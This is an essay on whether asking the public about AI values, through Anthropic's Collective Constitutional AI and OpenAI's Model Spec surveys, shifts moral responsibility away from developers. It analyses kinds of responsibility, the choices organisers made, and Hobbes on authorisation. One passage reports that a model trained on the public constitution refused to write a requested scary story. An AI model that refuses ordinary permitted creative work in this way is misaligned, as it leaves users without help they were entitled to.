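# Does Asking the Public About AI Values Shift Moral Responsibility Away from AI Developers?

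## Value choices in AI and the kinds of responsibility for them

An AI developer is the company that trains and releases a model, as distinct from the firms and people who use it. Developers decide how their models treat matters on which people disagree, such as politics, sex, and what to tell someone who may be in danger. Some developers have begun to ask members of the public what the models should do. If a developer asks the public which values to build in and something then goes wrong, does the public bear some of the moral responsibility, and does the developer bear less?

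One such decision is whether a chatbot should write political messages tailored to one kind of voter, a practice known as microtargeting. The University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study* (2024) gives the example of a 28-year-old, non-religious, liberal woman with a degree. She receives a very different message than someone with other traits would, because each message appeals to its reader's values and weak spots. A language model can write thousands of such messages.

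In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the models not to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The models may write a persuasive speech for Candidate X, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In the hardest of the sample cases, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate. The model may give him information on subjects he cares about and general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor persuasion to him, because otherwise anyone could get round the rule by posing as the target. OpenAI's stated reasons for the rule were intellectual freedom, the integrity of civic conversation, and caution as models become more persuasive.

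Reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere, but any choice benefits somebody. A ban hurts small campaigns that cannot afford consultants, while a rich party can hire people to write the same letters. Lifting the ban helps whoever is most willing to exploit voters' fears. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is general, because a moderate position between left and right is still political and doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, the philosopher John Rawls had already abandoned neutrality of effect because institutions such as schools skew the social climate whatever their aims.

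Some defaults are still more partisan than others. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping their approval about equal. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated chatbot answers on 20 divisive issues, and on every issue some answer won high approval from both sides. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph did especially well, with the two sides' approval differing by less than 5% on average. The models' ordinary answers were less even. Those from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama pleased liberals more, while those from Grok did not. A developer can therefore do better or worse by this standard, but somebody still has to choose the standard. It also covers only how people like a chatbot's answers on issues such as abortion or gun control, and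 doesn't settle whether the chatbot should help write the campaign letter.

### How a written rule gets into a model

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. At that stage it has no consistent way of handling campaign letters. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of several answers is better. The developer uses a written statement of how the model should behave to guide this later training and judge the results. Anthropic calls its statement a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec.

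According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an existing Claude model uses the constitution to write practice conversations, write answers that fit the document's values, and rank possible answers. Anthropic can then train later models on this material. If the constitution discouraged targeted manipulation, for example, the existing model would write conversations in which a user asks for a manipulative letter, and would rank a refusal that offers other help above the letter. Training on many such comparisons would make the next model more likely to refuse.

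*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgment over strict rules and keeps a short list of things Claude should never do, whereas OpenAI ranks its rules. Users and businesses can override OpenAI's defaults but not its hard rules, among which it placed the ban on targeted manipulation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" as value-laden, and reports that dozens of people have contributed text and that a broad set of staff approves the final changes. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

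A model may not follow a rule its developer has written. OpenAI explains that training may lag behind its Model Spec or accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and that it can never cover every situation. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own documents and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but lower on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but OpenAI conceded in October 2026 that its models do not fully reflect the revised Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Responsibility for a chatbot's conduct therefore covers both choosing the rule and making the model follow it, and developers who consult the public ask mostly about the rule.

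A public input exercise, or value elicitation, is any organised attempt to learn from the public which values an AI system should follow. It takes three main forms. In a survey, many people separately answer questions or rank sample answers, as about 1,000 people did for OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). A mini-public is a small group, usually chosen by lot to mirror a population, whose members learn about an issue, deliberate and give a judgment. For a collectively written constitution, participants propose and vote on principles, and the organisers turn the popular ones into a document for training a model, as Anthropic tried in 2023.

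### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose a developer lets its chatbot write targeted political messages. A campaign consultant uses it to write 50,000 letters to pensioners. Each letter exploits the reader's fear of losing an income that nobody is threatening, and many of the pensioners change their vote. Who is responsible?

People who disagree about whether asking the public shifts responsibility away from developers may have different kinds of responsibility in mind. *Responsibility in a complex world* (Pesch, 2020) separates causal responsibility, accountability and moral responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being at fault for something that has happened from having duties. Separating five kinds of responsibility helps in the pensioners' case.

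Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The developer, the consultant, the firm that sold the addresses and the post office all contributed. Nobody would blame the post office, so contributing to an outcome isn't enough to make someone blameworthy.

Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame for what one did, given one's control and knowledge. The consultant is the obvious candidate. The developer joins the consultant if it could have foreseen letters of this kind, could have prevented them at a reasonable cost, and had no good reason for letting them through. (Responsibility covers credit too, though talk of holding people responsible typically comes up where blame is in the air, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes.)

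A developer can be answerable without being blameworthy, because answerability means only owing others an explanation and justification of what one did. The pensioners can fairly ask the developer why its chatbot wrote such letters, and the developer may have a good reply, perhaps that it tested the model carefully and the consultant disguised the requests.

Liability means owing compensation or facing a penalty, with or without moral fault. A strict election law might fine the developer even though it took every reasonable precaution, and a developer that was careless might face no penalty under a lax law.

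Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well in future. Here it would include watching for campaigns like the consultant's and correcting the model in response. A developer can owe different things to its paying customers and to voters who have never used the product. People can also disagree about how a developer should carry out this duty. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring use after release. Some may think that careless and others sensible, but they would all be judging how OpenAI carried out its own responsibility.

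Because a developer can have one of the five kinds of responsibility without another, public input could affect one kind without affecting the rest. A vote might conceivably reduce the developer's blame for a bad rule, but it could hardly transfer the duty to monitor, since voters have no access to the usage records and cannot retrain the model.

### Control and knowledge

An agent is usually considered blameworthy for something only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. These conditions correspond to two excuses for wrongdoing that go back to Aristotle, "I was forced" and "I didn't know". The second condition includes what she should have known because ignorance is a poor excuse when it comes from not bothering to look.

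Van de Poel and Sand note that philosophers commonly assume nobody is responsible for what lies beyond their control, but add that one can ask which kind of control each kind of responsibility requires. A developer does not control what the consultant types, but it does control how it trains the model to respond, whether it watches for abuse, and whether it withdraws a model that misbehaves. OpenAI also wrote its ban with manipulation in mind, so it could not later claim that it did not know of the danger.

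A person who answers a survey has far less control over a model than its developer does. She is one of about a thousand participants, and she sees a handful of sample answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged individual prompts and did not necessarily consider wider effects, such as targeted persuasion on a mass scale. Because her control and her view of the effects are so limited, she could deserve at most slight blame for what a model later does.

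### Transfer, sharing and obscuring

In a variation of this example, the developer first asks a representative sample of a thousand people whether to allow targeted messages. Most say yes, the developer allows the messages, and the consultant sends the letters. A critic who complains that the company has "shifted responsibility" might mean any of three things.

Responsibility transfers if the developer now has less of it and the public has more. The two share it if the public gains some while the developer loses none. Consultation obscures responsibility if nobody's responsibility changes but outsiders find it harder to see whose it is, say because the company meets every complaint by pointing at the survey. (If the developer lost some and nobody gained any, the result could be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seemingly ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions.)

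When responsibility is shared in this sense, the developer does not have less of it just because the public takes on some. *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) rejects the assumption that each outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, which those involved must divide among them. On the paper's account, how responsible someone is depends on facts about that agent, the outcome and the relationship between the two, not on how responsible anyone else is. If two night guards agree to sleep through their shift and thieves empty the warehouse, neither guard can halve his blame by pointing at the other. Similarly, the consultant's malice does not reduce the developer's blame for whatever it did wrong.

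Other people's involvement can still affect a developer's responsibility by changing the facts about the developer. If a law gave a citizens' panel the final decision on targeted messages, the developer would have less control over the rule and perhaps less blame for it. Any reduction in blame would result from the developer's loss of control, not from the panel's gain.

Financial liability, unlike blame, can be a fixed total divided among those responsible. When a court sets damages at a million dollars, each dollar one defendant pays reduces what the others owe by a dollar. This may be part of why people so naturally think of all responsibility as a fixed total.

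### What asking the public might change

A developer that consults nobody is responsible for the values it chooses. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. This gives the company control in a fairly plain sense, and its published reasons for the rules show that it has thought about their effects. Perfect neutrality is impossible, so the developer had to pick some default, but it is still responsible for its choice because it could have picked a different one.

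A lone developer's choice seems wrong partly because the staff of one company settle a contested question for millions of people who never agreed to it, and consultation might change that. OpenAI holds that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and it names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its survey work. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others. If asking the public gives a developer that right, people can no longer object that the developer had no authority to decide. They can still object to the outcome, because a legitimate decision can be a mistake.

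A surgeon whose operation leads to a known complication has wronged the patient if she did not consent, but not if she consented after the surgeon explained the risks. Similarly, a public that knowingly asked for targeted messages would seem to have authorised the developer to act in the public's name. If the developer had committed beforehand to following the public's answer, it would also have given up some control.

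The sceptic replies that a patient accepts a risk to her own body, whereas the pensioners who got the letters may never have seen the survey. Companies also don't usually commit to following the public's answers. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI selected the prompts, reviewed the resulting proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. The website LLMBase reports that participants gave substantial support to more tailored political content, which OpenAI declined to allow. OpenAI may well have been right, given what the participants had not considered. But a company that can overrule the public is still in control when it agrees with them. The developer's knowledge is another reason to hold it responsible. Once it has asked people what they fear from a model, it can't release the model anyway and then say that nobody warned it.

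## Who decides at each step of a public input exercise

The simplest argument that asking the public shifts responsibility is that it shifts control, and people deserve blame only for what they could control. If the public decides whether a chatbot may write targeted campaign letters, and the developer only carries out the decision, then complaints about the rule should go to the public, just as complaints about an ugly house go to the client who ordered it rather than the builder.

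The argument depends on who decides. In any public input exercise, somebody has to choose whom to invite, what to ask, which answers to discard, how to combine the rest, how to word the result and whether to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published enough about one exercise to show who made most of these choices.

### Collecting rules from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the method and lists who did what. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project collected the public's views, with advice from Anthropic's Liane Lovitt. These three and Anthropic's Deep Ganguli turned the results into a constitution, and Anthropic's Thomas Liao trained the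 models.

The organisers hired a survey company, PureSpectrum, to find a sample that mirrored American adults in age, gender, income and region. They could not match the sample by race because they depended on the categories PureSpectrum tracked. They also accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter had produced a lot of spam. The filter was sensible, but it excluded many people whom chatbots may affect. The pensioners who received the consultant's letters, for example, might well have failed the screening.

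The 1,002 participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers gave participants 21 "seed" statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, because people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to propose. Huang and colleagues call the choice of seeds subjective but doubt that it made much difference, given how many other statements there were. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear almost word for word in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, including the statements about being as helpful as possible and about not endorsing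 torture, slavery or cruelty. Participants voted for these, and other seeds failed, such as one telling the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Still, the organisers wrote a fair part of the public constitution, which participants then approved.

The organisers also moderated the statements against criteria they had set in advance. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant on the grounds that the model had no means of reporting anything and no principle in a constitution could give it one. That was true of the chatbot they had, but what a chatbot can do depends on what its developer connects it to. Someone who wanted the chatbot to alert the authorities to a fraudulent campaign was asking for a different product, and the exercise covered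 only the wording of the rules for the existing one.

### Turning votes into principles

To decide which of the 275 statements had enough support, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who voted alike sit close together, and then sorts them into clusters. In this case there were two opinion groups. A statement's score is the product, over all the opinion groups, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with it:

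GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g

Here s is the statement and g is an opinion group. The score is 1 if everyone agrees with the statement and 0 if no one in at least one group does. The organisers settled on a cut-off of 0.723.

Suppose the two groups are the same size. If 98% of one group and 70% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686 and fails. A statement with 86% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.731 and passes, although average support for the two statements is almost the same, at 84% and 85.5%. If the 70% rose to 73%, the averages would be identical, but the more divisive statement would still fail, with a score of 0.715.

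The rule is demanding even when the groups do not differ. A statement with 84% support in both groups scores 0.706, which is too low to pass. The rule also does not account for group size. If one group has 900 members and the other 100, a statement with 95% support in the large group and 70% in the small one scores 0.665 and fails, although 92.5% of all participants agree with it.

Huang and colleagues had a good reason for choosing this measure, which was to guard against a tyranny of the majority. Many democracies require more than a bare majority for constitutional changes. But how much a minority's objection should count is also a question of values, and the participants did not vote on it. The choice mattered most for the statements that divided people. Those that failed included one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should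 put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution therefore does not settle the issue, and how the model handles it depends on the rest of its training.

The organisers chose the cut-off to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had as many, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They wanted a fair comparison between the two constitutions, and they expected their unmodified training method to work more reliably with a document of similar length. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements missed the cut. If Anthropic's staff had written a longer constitution, the public would have needed less agreement to get a rule into theirs. Huang and colleagues concede that no threshold was the "true" one, and say they could instead have kept every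 statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

Three members of the team then merged overlapping statements, reducing ten about objectivity and bias to four, for example. The team thought an idea should not get extra weight merely because several people had submitted it, although Anthropic's constitution repeats some ideas and uses the word "harmless" six times. Finally, they reworded the statements as instructions for comparing two answers, which is the form the training method uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

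### What the participants changed

The participants still influenced the result. About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlap with those in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on the standard constitution and kept everything else the same, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the constitutions. The models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it, the public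 model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The public constitution had no measurable effect on political lean. Both models represented liberal opinion better than conservative opinion, even though the participants mirrored the adult population on several measures.

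Some differences in the models' behaviour come from particular principles. The public constitution contains the line "Choose the response that is least scary", and Anthropic's has no equivalent. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model began one about a girl alone in her house at night, and the public model declined. The participants' votes very probably caused that refusal. But someone who agrees that an AI shouldn't be scary may be thinking of a threatening machine, not ghost stories. The organisers had not shown participants examples of how a principle might affect a model's answers, and later said they should improve this.

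The participants also had no say in how to resolve conflicts between principles. Their constitution favours answers that go along with a conversation "without filter" as well as answers that are least scary and least harmful. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, but say that in practice these decisions need much more human input. The researchers also could not directly measure how closely the model followed its constitution. In the *SpecEval* audit, Anthropic's models did best, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged only 84% compliance. Even if the public wrote the whole constitution, it would still depend on the developer to make the model follow it.

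The principles don't specifically address political campaigns. Several of them, such as those on human autonomy and on not leading people on, are relevant to the consultant's letters but leave much room for interpretation. Anthropic's own constitution at least mentions manipulative activity. If the public model had written the letters, it would be hard to say that the participants had either chosen or forbidden this.

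### How OpenAI turned rankings into proposals

OpenAI gave its participants a different task. It had already run pilots with about 1,000 people when it published a new version of its Model Spec in February 2025. In August it reported a larger attempt to compare the Spec with public opinion, involving about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

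OpenAI's researchers selected the prompts, which came from an imaginary user and raised matters on which people might reasonably differ. According to *CoVal*, a follow-up by OpenAI staff (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the prompts covered twelve principles in the Spec, including those on erotica and targeted political manipulation. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining the ranking. Participants also scored criteria that OpenAI had prepared for judging answers, and could write their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec or propose rules for it.

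People can see what they are choosing more clearly with concrete answers than with abstract principles, which would have helped the Americans who voted on scariness. But participants could react only to situations that OpenAI had thought of, while people using Polis could raise subjects that no employee of the developer had considered.

To find out whether people agreed with the Spec, the researchers built a "Model Spec Ranker", a language model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

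The 80% figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, which isn't quite the same as agreement with the Spec. OpenAI warns that the document leaves much open, that a different model might read it differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its readings. Where the Spec is vague, such a model may favour whatever people tend to like, which would make the Spec look more popular than it is.

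To turn the rankings into rules, someone had to infer what the participants wanted. Suppose a participant sees the father who asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate, and she gives first place to an answer that appeals to his worries about his daughters. She may think chatbots should be free to tailor political persuasion, or only that people who ask to be persuaded themselves should get it. She may also have just found the other three answers dull. Her written explanation helps, but different readings of it lead to different rules.

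OpenAI tried two ways of making this inference. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

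OpenAI never took the final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Staff reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not reveal. OpenAI had also decided that it would be less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

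### Which proposals OpenAI adopted

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one of the changes that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, keeps the exception, and adds that the rule applies to any politician, party or campaign. The change made the Spec clearer but did not permit the tailored messages that many participants favoured, which OpenAI rejected because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale.

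A large share of participants also wanted the chatbot to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it had already intended to allow this, but deferred the change because doing so responsibly needed more research and product work. It also pointed out that participants had judged such answers in isolation, without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

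These are reasonable grounds for caution. They also show how much control the participants had over these subjects. Where they agreed with OpenAI's principles, their responses helped to improve the wording. Where they wanted something that OpenAI thought dangerous, they didn't get it, and where they wanted something that OpenAI also wanted, OpenAI decided when they would get it. (An organiser that presented this as shared power would invite the charge of participation-washing, though OpenAI was open about having turned proposals down.)

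Two months later, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still ruled out tailored persuasion. In one example, a user asks for social media posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain by playing on their economic anxieties, and the model is supposed to refuse. It also still barred erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. According to a note in the document, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec came out in May 2024, and OpenAI was exploring the idea. This demand therefore began more than a year before the survey.

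By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults. In the post, quoted in AllSides' *OpenAI to ‘Relax’ Restrictions for Adults, Will Allow ‘Erotica’* (2025), he wrote that the company had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health, which had made it less useful to many others, and that new tools now made it safe to relax the restrictions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Altman told critics OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

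The remark is true, and it reflects a respectable view of how far a company should interfere with adults. But the decision to stop interfering was also OpenAI's, and it came seven weeks after the company had postponed the same change. In his post, Altman gave reasons related to safeguards and usefulness, not the survey's findings. OpenAI already planned to allow erotica, so the participants' support may not have affected the result.

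In March 2026 OpenAI listed public feedback as one of several things that usually prompt changes to the Spec, along with problems that staff find during development, changes in safety policy, and new products. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the October 2026 reorganisation of the Spec to the need for more capable models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz found that the new version left the company's "red line" principles unchanged and that the Spec was still the only source of rules at the highest level, which meant that nobody outside OpenAI could add one.

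### Deciding what the crowd meant

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues published a follow-up to the survey that used the criteria participants had written or rated. The dataset records what people wanted an answer to do or avoid, not only which answer they preferred. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. The researchers used language models to filter out unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory criteria, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

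The criteria come in two forms. The full version keeps conflicting views. The shorter version keeps at most four criteria per prompt, which language models and human reviewers selected for being popular, compatible and not repetitive. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

In one of their examples, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants on average supported criteria that the answer should state a clear moral objection to discrimination and that it should keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short version omits both. It instructs the model to warn the manager about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of having women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements aimed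 at men. Each of these instructions has support in the full list, but someone who read only the short version would see the business argument without the moral one, and so get a somewhat different idea of what the participants cared about.

The scoring of answers involves similar choices. For the full version, the researchers multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

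contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, it adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the score of an answer that meets it, because 2 is the fourth root of 16. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it adds 10. Participants did not see each other's criteria, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. One person with a strong preference can therefore outweigh 16 people with a milder one. With a square root instead of a fourth root, the 16 people would add 16 and outweigh the one person. Hitzig and colleagues say that their method isn't necessarily the best and invite others to try alternatives.

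The researchers tested the scores in a validation study, in which 982 participants, 685 of them from the original survey, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. This study went further than the 2025 study in checking the researchers' interpretation with participants, although the participants judged answers rather than changes to the Spec. The dataset does not commit OpenAI to anything, either. The researchers stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not the company's, and that a higher score is not always better, because what the crowd wants may conflict with principles such as safety.

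### Control and influence

A rough test of whether someone controlled a decision is to ask what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If the Americans on Polis had mostly disagreed with the statement about scariness, the public model would probably have written the story, so as a group they controlled that part of its behaviour. The preferences of OpenAI's participants took effect only with the company's consent, because OpenAI could have refused to allow tailored political messages even if all the participants had ranked the tailored message first.

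The developers pass the same test much more easily. OpenAI could have chosen other prompts, read the rankings differently, or approved different changes. Anthropic and its partner could have used another sample or another way of counting. They gave up some discretion by using a formula to select statements, and the constitution contains principles that a professional would be unlikely to write, such as choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". But they chose the formula, and Anthropic remained free not to use the result in its products. Public exercises range from asking for opinions to handing over the decision, and neither company let the public decide what to release.

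In these exercises, employees of the developer helped to decide what counted as public support for rules that would govern the developer's own kind of product. A defender could compare them to a returning officer, who draws up the ballot and counts the votes but isn't thought to have chosen the winner. In an election, though, the law fixes the counting rule in advance, and the officer does not work for one of the candidates. The employees may have decided well. Huang and colleagues tried to keep their choices neutral and published their data and code so that others could try different ones. Their good faith makes blame for those choices less likely, but the public still did not make them.

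Participants may still bear some responsibility, because influencing a decision can be enough. If a passenger talks a driver into overtaking on a blind bend and they hit someone, we blame her too, because she could see the bend, knew what might happen, and made a difference by urging the driver on. A participant can be in a similar position. One of the criteria in the hiring example was that the chatbot should help the manager as long as its advice stayed within the law. Participants on average rated it negatively, but anyone who understood it and rated it 10 was recommending that a chatbot help people discriminate. If OpenAI had adopted the recommendation, that person would share some of the blame for the result. Since OpenAI did not, they are at most to blame for making the recommendation.

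Most participants are much further removed from the outcome than the passenger is. The people who voted for less scary answers could hardly have foreseen that an AI would refuse to tell a ghost story. Even where participants' influence makes them partly responsible, it does not reduce the developer's responsibility, just as the passenger's urging does not excuse the driver, who could have ignored her.

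Huang and colleagues, who organised the Anthropic exercise, treat it as a serious matter to defend a model's principles by appealing to democracy or to what the public wants. They do not claim that their participants' input represents the will of the American public.

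## Whether a sample of the public can authorise a company

People sometimes have to answer for acts they did not control. A woman who gives her brother power of attorney before she goes abroad can't control the price he accepts for her house, but the sale binds her because he made it in her name. Perhaps the public can give a developer a similar power. Survey participants could then be answerable for a model they don't control, so long as they had authorised the company to decide for them.

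As an argument for transferring responsibility, this has four steps:

1. A developer that chooses the values of a chatbot imposes them on millions of people, which nobody may do without legitimate authority.
2. A fair public process gives the developer that authority.
3. Whoever authorises an act is its author and is responsible for it.
4. The public is therefore responsible for the chatbot's values, and the developer, which acted in the public's name, is not.

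### Hobbes on authors and actors

The idea that authorising an act makes someone its author goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) compared a representative to a stage actor, whose words belong to someone else, the author. Authority is the right to do something, and the author can lend it to the actor. An agreement the actor makes with that authority binds the author as if she had made it herself.

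Pitkin (1964), in *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, calls Hobbes's concept peculiar and one-sided because the representative exercises his right freely while the people he represents are responsible for what he does. In a related modern account, *A Public Conception of Political Authority* argues that an authority is legitimate when it acts "in our name" rather than merely for us, and that its rules are then our rules, for which we are responsible. But it also maintains that an authority can be tyrannical even if people consent to it and its procedures are fair, so it gives little support to the claim that a fair process is enough.

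Hobbes also set conditions that a developer would find hard to meet. He held that a crowd has a common representative only if every member agrees to him. In an assembly that everyone has authorised, the majority speaks for all, but a majority cannot create that authority. If 700 of 1,000 participants vote to allow tailored political messages, their vote may count as the decision of all 1,000, but not of the millions of people who never agreed to let those participants represent them.

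People who give a representative unlimited authority are the authors of everything he does, but if they set limits, they are the authors only of what he does within them. A participant who approves of messages that address a pensioner's interests has therefore not authorised a letter that invents a threat to the pensioner's income. If an actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement he makes binds him alone, since there is "no author but himself". On this account, a developer that falsely announced that the public had chosen its rules would be their only author.

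A company can also change its text after consulting the public. Pitkin quotes the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's objection that a people can want today what a certain man wants, but cannot sensibly promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec 14 months after it published the results of its survey, so the participants had not approved the reorganised text.

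Hobbes's sovereign need not consult his subjects or pursue their interests, though Pitkin remarks that undergraduates often assume he must because Hobbes calls him their representative. His subjects authorise him whether or not he consults them. Survey participants are in the reverse position, because the company asks them what they want but they don't hand over any right to decide.

### Who appointed the participants

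For a developer to get the public's authorisation through a survey, the public must authorise the participants, and the participants must then authorise the developer. Participants whom nobody has authorised can give permission only for themselves.

Brown (2006), in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, examined whether members of citizens' juries, consensus conferences and similar bodies are authorised to represent others. Democracies usually authorise representatives in one of three ways: voters elect them, elected officials appoint them, or a recognised profession certifies their expertise. Members of citizen panels are not authorised in any of these ways. The Danish and Dutch legislatures had sponsored panels, but only to give advice.

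Choosing participants by lottery does not supply the missing authority. Citizens could agree to a system in which a lottery picks their rulers, but the draw itself is not an act of consent. Lotteries disappeared from republican constitutions at the end of the eighteenth century partly because consent had become important to political legitimacy. Brown also points out that a lottery gives people an equal probability of taking part, not an equal opportunity, because people who are not drawn have no other way to take part.

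A jury's power to bind people comes from the law, not from the partly random way its members are chosen, and the law limits it to deciding matters of fact or, at most, of law. If a shop picked 12 customers at random and they found a man guilty of shoplifting, the shop would have no right to lock him up, even if the 12 were representative of the local population. A developer that runs its own survey is more like the shop than the court.

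The public cannot remove participants or punish them for poor judgment, either. Brown finds that members of citizen panels are not accountable to constituents, organisers or anyone else, except that they must defend their arguments to one another. He still sees value in the panels because their members have a "lay authority" to contribute what they have learned from their own lives, which can improve other people's decisions. A developer that wants to act in the public's name needs more than participants' authority to speak. Participants in OpenAI's exercise ranked answers separately, so they didn't even have to defend their arguments to one another.

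Parkinson (2003), in *Legitimacy problems in deliberative democracy*, starts from the standard that a decision is legitimate to the extent that everyone subject to it assents after taking part in genuine deliberation. No large society could meet this standard, so he tentatively proposes representation as a solution and distinguishes the legitimate uses of statistical samples from those of elected representatives. For example, a sample can show what different kinds of people think, while an election appoints someone whom voters can later remove.

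Parkinson, in *The legitimation of deliberative democracy*, examined four deliberative experiments in Britain's National Health Service and found that people in policy disputes used competing claims to represent others strategically against each other. In a dispute over AI, a developer could easily cite its thousand participants while a charity for older people cited its members, and neither could settle the dispute by showing that its people were typical. Parkinson suggests connecting participants with outsiders through publicity as well as representation, and linking several institutions that work at different stages of a decision. A survey could be one of these if a body with its own authority then took up the results.

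### Landemore and Lafont on representation by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore is much more favourable to random selection in her book *Open Democracy*. As Mansbridge explains in the introduction to a symposium on the book, Landemore separates representation from elections and puts ordinary citizens at the centre of politics. Elections favour certain kinds of people, so those who win power and set the agenda never look much like the public. Landemore instead proposes randomly selected assemblies of 150 to about a thousand people, which would meet for an extended period, take proposals from other citizens, and send central issues to a referendum.

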